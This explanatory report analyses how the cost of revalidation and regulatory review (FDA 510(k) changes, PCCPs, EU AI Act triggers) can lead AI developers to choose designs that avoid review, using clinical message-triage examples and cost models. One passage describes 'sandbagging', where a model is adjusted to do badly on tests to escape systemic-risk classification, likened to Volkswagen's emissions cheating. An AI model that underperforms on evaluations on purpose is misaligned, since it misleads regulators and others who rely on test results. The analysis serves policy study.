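# How revalidation costs push AI developers toward designs that avoid safety review

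## How AI products change and when a change requires a new review

Banks, medical device makers and developers of large AI models often have to test a product and document the results before they use or release it. Some rules require them to do this again when the product changes, while others apply only to products of a certain kind or above a certain size. These reviews take time and money, and a developer can often build the same product in more than one way. If one design would trigger an expensive review and another would not, the developer has a reason to choose the second. This raises the questions of whether developers act on that incentive and whether the designs that avoid review are less safe than the ones they replace.

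Here, a product's design means the way it produces its behaviour. A company might train a small model for a single task, or it might give written instructions to a large general-purpose model that another company built. Users may never notice the difference.

### One product and five ways to improve it

One example of an AI product is a tool that marks patients' messages to their clinic as urgent or not. Staff cannot read every portal or text message as it arrives, so the tool helps a nurse see a report of chest tightness before a request for a repeat prescription. At a US telehealth company that installed a similar tool for mental health crises, the median wait before a specialist saw a crisis message fell from nine hours to between 8 and 13 minutes, according to *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*.

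Suppose a clinic already has a message-sorting tool and wants it to miss fewer urgent messages. One option is to retrain the tool's own model. In a simple version, the tool counts the words in a message and multiplies each count by a number it learned in training (a parameter). If the total is high enough, the tool marks the message as urgent. Retraining on newer messages replaces those numbers. The developer controls the whole process. Training a model this small takes minutes, but doctors first have to label the new messages by hand, which can take weeks. The dataset, new model file and test scores provide a solid record of the work. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients’ Message Classifications*, built a model of this kind from 280 messages sent to a hospital system in Illinois. The model classified urgency correctly 76% of the time.

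Fine-tuning takes a general model that a company such as OpenAI has already trained on a vast range of text and trains it a little further on the clinic's own examples. This also changes parameters, but they usually sit on a vendor's computers, where the clinic can't see them. Shifa and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same messages. They trained on nine tenths of the messages and tested on the rest, repeating this until every tenth had been tested. Accuracy on urgency rose from 90% with written instructions alone to 97.5%. On the full task, which includes naming the topics of each message, it rose from 24% to 98%. The sample is small and comes from one hospital system. The exact figures are also doubtful, because the full-task score is oddly higher than the 96% the model reached on one component of that task. A fine-tuning run on so few messages is short, and it leaves a training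 file, a list of settings and a new named version. The clinic picks the examples, but the vendor decides how long the underlying model stays available.

Editing the prompt, the written instruction sent to the model with each message, changes no parameters. To classify urgency, Shifa and colleagues used a two-sentence prompt that told the model to answer yes if a message was medically urgent and no otherwise. A clinician who noticed that the tool was missing heart attacks could, in a minute, add a line about chest pain. Anyone with access to the text can edit it, and the old wording is lost unless someone saves it. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the end of its service for storing customers' reusable prompts and told developers to move the text into their own application code, where edits appear in the code's history if the company keeps one.

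How well a prompt works depends heavily on the model that receives it. In *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), a very small general model given only instructions scored 0.295 at judging the urgency of messages, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. A small model trained for the task scored 0.81. The test messages were artificial, and few clinics would choose to prompt such a weak model.

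A fourth option is to update the documents that the tool retrieves. The model receives text from these documents when it is used, such as the clinic's guidelines on dangerous symptoms or old messages that doctors have already labelled. Updating them also leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The person who maintains the documents controls the change, and may be a nurse manager who has never met the engineers. Replacing a document takes minutes, and any record of the change may be kept separately from the software's records.

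Retrieved text can change results substantially. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, tested thirteen versions of a message-sorting tool on 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Doctors had identified a hazard in 165 of the messages. With instructions alone, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49 of them. When the tool also retrieved eight similar messages with their labels, the model caught only 36, though its false alarms fell from 237 to 151. In *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, by contrast, retrieval brought a model's ratings of emergency patients close to those of expert nurses, well ahead of a model with a prompt alone. Both experiments added retrieval to a tool that had none, which is a bigger change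 than replacing a guideline with a newer edition, so they are a poor guide to the size of the effects of routine updates.

Finally, the clinic can move to a vendor's newer model. The clinic edits only one line of code, the model's name, but everything inside the model may change. The vendor largely sets the timing. OpenAI lets customers keep using dated versions of its models until a published shutdown date. It gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance calls for a faster shutdown. On 14 October 2026 it announced that GPT-4o would shut down on 14 January 2027. Fine-tuned versions shut down with their base model, so a clinic that had built the Illinois tool on OpenAI's own service would have had three months to replace it. The record of such a change consists of the vendor's notice, the new name in the code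 and any comparison the clinic runs.

OpenAI advises customers to run typical requests through both the old and new models before switching, and the Medicaid results support that advice. With the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 53 of the 165 hazards, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 49, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 3. These are rival products, and successive versions of one product may differ less. But a clinic that switched from GPT-5.5 to Gemini could not have predicted the drop from the wording of the prompt.

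### Validation, revalidation and change control

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, defines software validation as confirming with objective evidence that the software's specifications fit users' needs and intended uses, and that the software can consistently meet those specifications. *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) sets out FDA's approach. It remains current except for its section on software for production and quality systems, which FDA's *Computer Software Assurance* replaced.

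The Medicaid study is an example of what this involves for a message-sorting tool. Basu and colleagues first wrote down a target for a tool that would work without a doctor, which was to catch at least 80% of hazards and correctly pass at least 80% of harmless messages. Three doctors labelled every test message without seeing any tool's answer. The researchers chose the alarm thresholds on a separate set of 710 messages and froze them before running the 2,000 test messages. No version of the tool met the target.

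Revalidation means testing and documenting a changed product again, with or without a regulator's approval. FDA expects manufacturers to re-establish that software is valid after any change, however small. It also expects them to work out how the change could affect the whole system and to retest vulnerable parts they didn't mean to alter. FDA traced 242 of 3,140 device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of those 242 (79%), the manufacturer had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first release. These figures are old and leave out changes that went well, so they can't show the risk of a typical update.

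A small change can have a large effect in current systems. Two of the versions that Basu and colleagues tested used the same controller, with the same underlying ability to tell hazards from harmless messages, and differed only in the rule for turning its scores into actions. One version caught 154 of the 165 hazards but raised 1,674 false alarms. The other caught only 4 hazards, even though the developers had tuned its threshold for high sensitivity.

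No company can repeat every test after every edit, so companies use change control, a set of rules and procedures for deciding which changes need review before release. PIC/S, an association of medicines inspectorates, proposed a strict version in *Annex 22*, its July 2025 draft on AI in the manufacture of medicines. Manufacturers would have to document any change to a model, the system around it or the process it is used in, and either retest or fully justify not retesting. They would also need a way to detect unauthorised changes.

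Reviewers want a fixed version to test because the results describe only the version tested, not the product after it changes. PIC/S therefore limited its draft to models that are "static", meaning their parameters are final, and that always give the same output for the same input. An inspector can reproduce a failure in such a model. The draft excludes large language models from critical uses because they may answer the same question differently the second time.

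A product can still change after its model's parameters are final. A general model that draws on a collection of documents could meet the draft's definition of "static" even though its answers changed as documents were added. The draft's change-control clause covers the whole system, including these changes, but a manufacturer can follow it only if it knows that something has changed, and with a vendor's model it may not. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reconsidering the exclusion of generative AI from the draft. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's notice of a workshop planned for 30 June and 1 July 2026, includes the question of how manufacturers can keep track of changes when their AI runs on a supplier's cloud.

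FDA faces the same difficulty. FDA official Aldo Badano told an advisory meeting on generative AI that one challenge was models that do not come from the device's own manufacturer, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices. The agency proposes to test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, instead of the underlying model alone, according to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions. The agency left open how to handle changes that the vendor starts. In 2024, Innolitics had suggested that manufacturers rerun a fixed test every night to catch a vendor that changes its model without notice.

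### Three kinds of review trigger

A review trigger is the fact that makes a review necessary. In an event trigger, that fact is a change to an existing product. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains a US regulation that requires manufacturers of many kinds of device to obtain a new clearance before selling a version with a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device".

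A category trigger requires a review when a product belongs to a particular legal class. The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued jointly in April 2026, covers banks' statistical and quantitative models but not generative AI.

A quantity trigger applies when a measurement exceeds a limit. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP). This classification brings extra testing duties.

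These triggers treat the five ways of improving a product differently. FDA's event trigger depends on the possible effect of a change, whatever the technique. Its wording covers a new prompt that could make the tool miss heart attacks as well as it covers a retrained model, and FDA counts even a "tweak" as a design change. The trigger is weaker in practice because the manufacturer makes the first assessment, and an edit that takes a minute may never reach the people who assess changes. With a category trigger, the important choice comes earlier, when the developer decides what kind of product to build. A quantity trigger based on training compute does not capture changes to prompts and documents, because these use no training compute however much they alter the answers.

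When a device change needs no new clearance, FDA still requires the manufacturer to review, approve and document it, and to show the records to an investigator on request. Avoiding FDA's review therefore saves the manufacturer the difference in cost between an external review and an internal one, which may be large or small.

### Opportunity and conduct

The text of a rule can show that developers have an opportunity to avoid review, but showing that they took it requires evidence of what they did and why. Developers choose designs for many reasons unrelated to regulation. They might choose prompting because it needs little data and works the same day, or fine-tuning for its accuracy, which was higher in the Illinois study.

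Vendors also limit which designs developers can choose. OpenAI stopped offering self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4o shuts down. A clinic that replaces a fine-tuned GPT-4o with a prompted model that month might be avoiding a review, or it might equally be switching because its supplier no longer sells fine-tuning. Someone who had read only the rules could not tell which reason applied.

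## What counts as substitution and what counts as escape

When a clinic switches from fine-tuning to prompting, the switch is a substitution effect if the clinic would have kept the fine-tuned model had reviews cost the same for both designs. If it would have switched anyway, there was no substitution, even though the clinic now pays for fewer reviews.

### The counterfactual test

A design choice can count as substitution even if reviews are not the only reason for it, as long as the developer would have chosen differently without their extra cost. Suppose fine-tuning performs better than prompting but costs more to maintain. Let V be the value of the better performance to the developer, D the extra cost of fine-tuning excluding reviews, and R the extra cost of its reviews. A developer who cares only about money will choose fine-tuning if V is greater than D + R. If reviews cost the same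 for both designs, the developer will choose it if V is greater than D. Substitution therefore happens when V is between D and D + R.

When V is below D, the developer would choose prompting even without reviews, so the choice is an ordinary cost saving. When V is above D + R, the developer keeps fine-tuning and pays for the reviews.

Substitution is a form of what legal scholars call regulatory arbitrage. According to *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019), such arbitrage targets the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. Substitution differs from breaking the law. The UK tax authority's *No Safe Havens 2019 annex A glossary* (HMRC, 2019) separates tax evasion, which is always illegal, from avoidance, which keeps to the letter of the law but not its spirit. A device maker evades the rule if it changes its product in a way that needs clearance and sells the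 new version without applying, but not if it picks a different design for which the law requires no clearance.

Some conduct is hard to classify. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) lists ways companies might lawfully reduce their duties under the EU's AI Act. One is "sandbagging", or adjusting a model to do badly on tests so that regulators do not classify it as posing systemic risk. The paper compares this to the software Volkswagen installed to cut its cars' emissions during testing. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to US criminal charges over that software, so the comparison suggests that sandbagging may count as evasion.

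A rule-maker may also want developers to change their designs. HMRC's staff manual, the *Avoidance Handling Process*, gives saving in a tax-exempt account as an example of legitimate planning, because savers are using the relief for its intended purpose. Medical device regulation has a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lists future changes and test methods that a regulator authorises in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, under a PCCP that FDA had authorised with the original device. The developer retrained the model without a new submission, but the new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity and specificity. A company that chose an updatable design because a PCCP made its reviews cheaper would meet the counterfactual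 test for substitution. It would also be doing what FDA intended, and FDA would already have examined the plan.

Substitution counts as escape when the substitute carries a comparable risk but avoids the review that the other design would have had. *Perverse Innovation* (Burk, 2015) gives an example from farming. The EU regulated genetically modified crops so strictly that it approved only one application to plant them in two decades. Seed companies turned to using radiation and chemicals to change plants' genes at random, then selected the plants with useful traits such as herbicide tolerance. These crops needed essentially no review. Burk argues that they may be riskier than the crops they replaced, and companies had to withdraw some of them for high levels of natural toxins. If Burk is right about the risks, and right that companies switched to avoid review, this was escape.

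Yew and colleagues use a related term, "avoision", for conduct that follows the letter of a law but runs against its intent, and that makes economic sense. Escape differs in two ways. It depends on the remaining risk, which researchers can measure, rather than on what legislators intended. It also requires that review costs changed the decision. A strategy can make economic sense even if no company has followed it, and Yew and colleagues acknowledge that avoision under the AI Act was little documented in 2025.

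### Four premises and the evidence each needs

The argument that review costs push developers toward less safe designs has four premises:

1. The rules require a review of some designs and not of others that do the same job.
2. The difference in cost is large.
3. Developers choose designs because of that difference.
4. The designs they choose carry risks that the review would have caught.

If the first three are true, there is substitution. Escape requires the fourth as well.

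Evidence for unequal treatment (premise 1) must include the text of a rule and tests showing that both designs can do the job. Under the AI Act, for example, a company that makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system takes on the duties of the system's original provider. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company might prompt a model instead of fine-tuning it in order to argue that the modification was not substantial, even if the effect on the system's behaviour is the same. No court had ruled on that argument when they wrote, so the gap is possible but not established.

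Such gaps are likely where rules refer to technical features. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single general-purpose model can write children's stories, screen job applicants and produce computer code. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute, which are easy to measure but often poor guides to harm. The paper recommends that regulators target uses and effects instead.

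Showing that the cost difference is large (premise 2) requires the fees, staff hours and waiting time for both designs, including the internal testing that each needs anyway. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. These are forecasts of the total cost of compliance, so they do not show how much a developer would save by choosing one design over another. What counts as large also depends on the product. In the terms used above, R must be greater than V − D. A saving of $100,000 might determine the design of a small clinic's tool but make no difference to a product that earns millions.

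The developer's reasons (premise 3) are harder to establish. Trade officials face the same problem when an exporter alters a product slightly so that it falls outside an import duty. The EU's anti-dumping rule, *Article 13 Circumvention*, defines circumvention partly as a practice with "insufficient due cause or economic justification other than the imposition of the duty". When companies move assembly to another country, officials also check whether the operation began or grew substantially after the investigation opened, or just before. Timing could help establish an AI developer's reasons too. A developer that moved to prompting in the month a new review rule took effect, when no better model had come out, would be a more convincing case than one that moved a year earlier. Internal memos would be better evidence still, and so would different designs sold by the same company in two countries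 with different rules.

The anti-dumping test is stricter than the test for substitution because prompting nearly always has some economic justification apart from reviews. A developer could cite that justification even if it would have chosen fine-tuning had reviews cost the same.

A company's chance to save money by avoiding review is weak evidence that it chose a design for that reason, because companies leave many legal gaps unused. *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) cites work by the legal scholar Victor Fleischer on what holds them back: legal limits, transaction costs, and professional, ethical and political constraints. A hospital supplier might decide that an awkward conversation with its customers would be worse than the review. Companies can also respond more strongly to some rules than to others. In *Tax Avoidance, Evasion, and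 Administration*, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2002) argue that governments' policies can change how much tax avoidance takes place. If the same is true of reviews, a rate of substitution measured under one rule may poorly predict the rate under another.

To show that the chosen designs carry risks that review would have caught (premise 4), researchers need evidence about both the designs and the reviewers. They can run a chosen design and its alternative on the same cases, as the Medicaid study did. They would also need records of the faults that reviewers find and make developers correct. A tool that misses more heart attacks is more dangerous, but if reviewers rarely notice this fault, its developer has not escaped a review that would have helped.

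### A worked example

A hypothetical developer can build a message-sorting tool by fine-tuning a model or by prompting a vendor's model, and plans to update it every month for a year. Each update to the fine-tuned model costs $30,000, including routine testing, and has a 50% chance of needing an external review, which costs $150,000. Each update to the prompted model costs $10,000 and never triggers an external review.

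Without reviews, twelve updates cost $360,000 for the fine-tuned model and $120,000 for the prompted one, a difference of $240,000. The developer should expect six of the twelve fine-tuning updates to need a review, which adds $900,000 and raises the difference to $1,140,000.

Suppose the fine-tuned model's better performance is worth $600,000 over the year. Without reviews, the developer would choose fine-tuning and come out $360,000 ahead. With reviews, fine-tuning would leave it $540,000 worse off than prompting, so it chooses the prompted model. This is substitution because the reviews reversed the choice. Whether it is also escape depends on what the prompted model gets wrong, which these figures don't measure.

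Fine-tuning would again be the better choice if the chance of a review fell below 20% or the price of each review fell below $60,000.

### Freezing, bundling and delay

The developer could also save on reviews without changing the design, either by never updating the fine-tuned model or by bundling several updates into one release and paying for a single review.

Machine learning researchers study a version of this problem without regulation, in which a model becomes less accurate as the world changes but replacing it costs money. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) counts validation and governance work among the costs of retraining too early, and a build-up of out-of-date predictions as the cost of retraining too late. In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) add the cost of retraining to the cost of errors and prove an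 upper limit on how many times a developer should retrain. The limit is T − √(c/g), where T is the number of periods, c is the cost of retraining once, and g is the most money that one extra period's data could save by improving the predictions made in any period.

For a product that ages slowly, g might be $800 a month. If retraining costs $30,000, the limit over twelve months is 5.9, so the developer should retrain at most five times. A 50% chance of a $150,000 review raises the expected cost of retraining to $105,000 and lowers the limit to 0.5, so the developer should never retrain.

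Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, write that the paperwork and cost of reassessing changes often lead manufacturers in the EU to sell devices with a static AI model. This is the judgement of a group of experts, one of whom works for the device maker Philips, and they don't say how many such devices there are. Manufacturers can also have a reason to freeze a model that is unrelated to cost. According to *A decade of review in global regulation and research*, regulators in China and Japan tend to approve only "locked" versions of AI devices, so a manufacturer there may freeze its model whatever reviews cost.

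Bundling updates reduces the number of reviews but cannot hide a change. FDA tells manufacturers to assess simultaneous changes both separately and together, and to compare the new version with the last version FDA cleared. In the example, suppose the developer still prepares all twelve updates but releases them in three groups of four. If each group needs a review, the reviews cost $450,000 and the difference between the designs is $690,000. That exceeds the $600,000 value of the better performance by $90,000, so the prompted model is still the better financial choice. The assumption that every group needs a review is close to accurate, because if each update independently has a 50% chance of needing one, a group of four has a 94% chance of containing at least one that does.

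With two groups of six, the difference falls to $540,000 and fine-tuning appears to be the better choice. The developer could also save money by merging each group into a single training run. With three merged runs at $30,000 each, the difference would be only $420,000.

These sums leave out delay. As *When to Retrain* (2026) points out, the old model goes on making predictions between the decision to retrain and the release of the new version. A review lengthens that wait, and bundling lengthens it further because finished updates must wait for the rest of the group. Suppose each review takes a month, and delaying one update by a month costs the developer $10,000 in lost performance. In a group of four monthly updates, the first waits three months for the others, the second waits two and the third waits one. All four then wait another month for the review. Over a year, three such groups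 add up to 30 months of waiting, which costs $300,000.

The table compares each response with the prompted model, whose updates go live immediately. The net gain is the $600,000 value of better performance minus the extra spending and the cost of delay.

| Response | Extra spending | Cost of delay | Net gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the fine-tuned model, with no reviews | $240,000 | $0 | $360,000 |
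| Update it, with separate reviews | $1,140,000 | $60,000 | −$600,000 |
| Bundle into three releases | $690,000 | $300,000 | −$390,000 |
| Bundle into two releases | $540,000 | $420,000 | −$360,000 |
| Never update it | −$120,000 | $780,000 | −$60,000 |

With delay included, two bundles are no longer enough to make the fine-tuned model competitive. The frozen model comes closest to prompting, losing by only $60,000 because it has no update costs. If holding back an update cost $5,000 a month instead of $10,000, the frozen model would beat prompting by $330,000. Without reviews, updating would cost $360,000, still slightly less than freezing. In that case, the reviews would lead the developer to keep its design and stop improving it.

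Expensive reviews may lead to little substitution in a field where products age slowly, because developers freeze their models instead of redesigning them. Patients may still be worse off, since a model that passed review years ago may no longer suit the people who use it.

### Hard cases

Many teams would use prompting even if reviews were free. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that had built AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Fourteen used existing models without further training. Two teams said general models already met their needs. Others said fine-tuning took a lot of work and that a new version of the underlying model could force expensive retraining. In a wider survey by the same researchers, 38% of practitioners ranked technical performance as their top priority, against 17% for compliance.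 The interviews began with the researchers' own professional contacts, and the published answers do not separate the cost of retraining from the cost of testing the result. Even so, these findings are good reason not to assume that a prompted product is a sign of substitution.

A tool from such a team may be just as dangerous as one whose developer was avoiding a review, but the remedy is different. Only a rule that also covered prompted models would bring this team's tool under review, because cheaper reviews for fine-tuned models would not change its design.

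A redesign may also lower the risk. Suppose the developer replaces its fine-tuned model with a fixed list of danger phrases, and the tool sends every message to a nurse, with any that match at the top of the queue. Making this change because of review costs is substitution, but it is not escape if patients are safer. Burk suggests that regulators could welcome innovative workarounds and penalise trivial ones, as patent law does when competitors "invent around" a patent. Novelty is the wrong thing to reward when the goal is safety, because a list of phrases is an old technique that could still be the safer choice.

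However, the risk has to be lower in actual use. Yew and colleagues describe companies adding a person who approves an AI system's output, which might take the system outside the AI Act's definition of AI. People tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the reviewer may let the same errors through even though the design looks safer.

The last difficulty arises when the vendor of the prompted model has already been through its own review. The developer has escaped review only if the vendor's review left out risks that a review of the fine-tuned tool would have covered. A vendor might test thoroughly whether its model helps people make weapons but never measure how often it misses chest pain in a patient's message. If the vendor had tested the model for reading such messages, with similar patients and the same prompt, few of those risks would have gone unreviewed.

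A review at one company can also reduce another company's safety effort. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a mathematical model in which a vendor first invests in safety and a specialist then adds to it. Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies share equally, and each company's cost is half the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit, so the product's safety level is 2. The vendor earns 2 and spends 0.5, for a profit of 1.5.

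Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the vendor, to reach at least 1.6. If the vendor adds nothing, the specialist will bring the product up to 1.6 because this is more profitable than leaving the market. The vendor is then better off than before, earning 1.6 and spending nothing, but safety falls from 2 to 1.6. Requiring the vendor to add at least one unit would bring safety back to 2, and Laufer and colleagues find that well-chosen standards for both companies can raise it above the unregulated level. The model has not been fitted to data on real companies, and the effect depends on the vendor knowing that someone else will make up the shortfall. The vendor can't count on this from a clinic that prompts its model without doing any review of its own.

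## The cost of updating a medical device that contains AI

The $150,000 review cost in the worked example was invented. For medical devices in the US, part of the real cost is public because FDA publishes its fees. Whether a manufacturer has to pay them depends on how it answers a short series of questions about its change to the device.

### FDA's test for a software change

By June 2026, FDA had authorised about 1,450 devices that contain AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most reached the market through a 510(k), a submission in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. When the manufacturer changes the software, it can use FDA's 2017 guidance to decide whether it needs another 510(k) before selling the new version.

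The manufacturer first considers why it is making the change. If it intends to make the device significantly safer or more effective, it will probably need a new 510(k) whatever else is true of the change. FDA counts a large improvement as a significant effect, just as it counts a large deterioration. For other changes, the manufacturer works through four questions:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the manufacturer can usually record the change and release it.
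2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specifications FDA last cleared? If so, the manufacturer probably doesn't need a new 510(k).
3. Does the change create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).
4. Could the change significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the manufacturer probably needs a new 510(k).

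A bug fix often needs no submission under the second question because it only returns the device to its cleared specifications. In one of FDA's examples, laboratory software cuts off a specimen's number at an invalid character, so "12345%678" becomes "12345" and a result may go to the wrong patient. The cleared specifications already covered invalid characters, so the manufacturer can correct the code, test it and record the change. In another example, a laboratory analyser mixes new records with old ones because the manufacturer worded a requirement badly, which could also lead to a wrong result. Fixing this requires a change to the specifications, so the manufacturer must go on to the third question.

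None of FDA's examples involves retraining a model on new data. The closest is an intensive care monitor whose manufacturer improves the algorithm that detects life-threatening heart rhythms. The new algorithm changes how many of these rhythms the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm, so the manufacturer needs a new 510(k) under the fourth question. Retraining usually has a similar effect. A manufacturer might argue that it is only restoring a model whose accuracy has slipped since clearance, which would fit the second question. FDA would still expect the manufacturer to analyse the effect on risk and performance, and a retrained model may get some cases wrong that the old one got right.

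A new type of input is likely to need a submission under the third question. FDA gives the example of a brain-wave monitor that displays two calculated measures. Adding a third measure creates a new risk of misdiagnosis, which could seriously harm the patient. That example concerns an output, but the reasoning also applies to an input such as the patient's age, since a wrong age could also cause a misdiagnosis.

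If a manufacturer concludes that a change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, it needs to submit a 510(k) even if every test goes as planned. If it decides against a submission and the tests then produce unexpected results, it has to reassess whether the change needs one.

### Fees, waiting and testing

The fees below come from FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply until 30 September 2027. The decision targets come from an unofficial guide, rapath's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA VI)*, and do not show how long manufacturers actually wait.

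| Submission | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 90 days |
| Special 510(k), for some changes to a company's own device | $28,653 | $7,163 | 30 days |
| De Novo request, for a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device | $191,020 | $47,755 | 150 days |
| Panel-track supplement, for major changes to a high-risk device | $509,386 | $127,347 | 180 days |

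The standard 510(k) fee rose by about 10% in October 2026. A manufacturer does not pay this fee if it uses an accredited outside reviewer, though the reviewer charges for its work. Most manufacturers also pay $13,785 a year to register, but this does not affect the choice between designs because they owe it whether or not they update a device. FDA expects its next fee agreement with industry to lower submission fees for US companies.

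The developer pays for its own testing whether or not it submits a new 510(k). Submitting one adds the fee, the preparation work, any extra evidence FDA wants and the wait for a decision. FDA does not publish a typical cost for that evidence. A new clinical study could cost far more than the fee, while a developer that can reuse old test data may spend little.

In the worked example, waiting for review could cost more than the review fees. Suppose FDA regulated the fine-tuned message-sorting tool as a device and charged its standard fee for each of the six expected reviews. The fees would total $171,918, instead of the $900,000 assumed earlier. If each reviewed update waited three months, at $10,000 a month, the delay would cost another $180,000. Fine-tuning would then be $8,082 better than prompting over the year, not counting the cost of preparing the submissions. If each submission cost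 more than $1,347 to prepare, prompting would again be the better choice. A small business, which pays lower fees, could spend up to $22,837 on each submission before that happened.

With these numbers, the fees alone would not make the developer change its design. Whether the total difference in cost is large enough to do so (premise 2) depends mainly on preparation, evidence and delay, and those costs can't be estimated from FDA's price list.

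### What a PCCP covers

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), a manufacturer can make planned changes without a new submission for each one. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, describes their three parts.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. FDA recommends limiting the list to a small number of specific changes. A manufacturer might plan to retrain its model on new data of the same kind, accept images from another make of scanner, or add an input such as the patient's age. The manufacturer also has to state how often it expects to update the device, whether software will make the changes automatically, and whether every hospital will receive the same version.

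The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It has four elements:

- **Data management:** where the training and test data will come from, and how the manufacturer will keep them separate.
- **Retraining:** what the manufacturer will change in the model, and what will prompt it to retrain.
- **Performance evaluation:** the tests and the results a new version must achieve.
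- **Update procedures:** how the new version will reach users, how the manufacturer will tell them about it, and how it will monitor the device afterwards.

If a new version fails a test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer has to record it and keep the old version. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the manufacturer may test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. Retesting is sensible when, for example, someone has mislabelled a test file, but the rule relies on the manufacturer to judge the cause honestly.

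The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, including the risk of bias against some patients, and explains how the tests will control those risks. The manufacturer has to consider each change alone and all of them together. A model might work well with either a new scanner or a new input such as age, but badly with both.

A PCCP cannot change what the device is for, so a plan for software that diagnoses one lung disease could not add a second. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* adds that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning or unrestricted replacement of the model. FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. If a manufacturer makes a significant change outside its plan without a new submission, FDA can treat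 the device as "adulterated and misbranded" and seek to seize it.

Because of these limits, PCCPs may favour companies that train their own models, which is the opposite of the push toward prompting in the worked example. A manufacturer that trains its own model can describe next year's retraining in some detail, but one that relies on a vendor's general model would struggle to describe a successor that the vendor has not yet built.

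A plan for future changes also adds costs, because the manufacturer has to foresee the changes, design the tests and put the plan through a full submission. According to Baumhardt, FDA's electronic form prevents manufacturers from using a Special 510(k), the route with the 30-day target, to add a plan to an existing device. Changing the plan later generally requires another submission, though a Special 510(k) may then be enough.

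### The Fibresolve update

IMVARIA, a California company, used a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) to update Fibresolve. The software reads chest CT scans and helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. When scans are inconclusive, a patient may need a surgical biopsy, which can be fatal. The FDA authorised the first version and its PCCP in 2024 through a De Novo request.

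Version 1 used only the scan. For version 2, IMVARIA added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can forcefully breathe out after a deep breath). The software combines the two models' outputs. If any of this added information is missing, it uses version 1 alone.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Some of the researchers work for IMVARIA. Version 2 had to identify more than 30% of the patients with the disease (its sensitivity) and correctly rule out more than 80% of those without it (its specificity). The plan also required evidence that version 2 was no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

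| Measure | Requirement | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Above 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% |
| Specificity | Above 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% |

Version 2 met all the requirements. It identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, three more than version 1, and raised 26 false alarms instead of 29. These differences could be due to chance. Among patients whose lung capacity was still close to normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of cases, so the new inputs did not help with the mild cases that are hardest to spot.

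The test was a good check that the update had not made Fibresolve much worse for patients like these, but a weaker check of how well the software works today. The patients came from two US centres, and about 86% of them were White. Their records came from registries and trials that collected them between 2005 and 2018, so the test could not reveal a problem with newer scanners. In the 137 patients with detailed scans of the kind Fibresolve is meant for, version 2's specificity was 84.5%, but the margin of error extended down to 76%, below the 80% required for the whole group.

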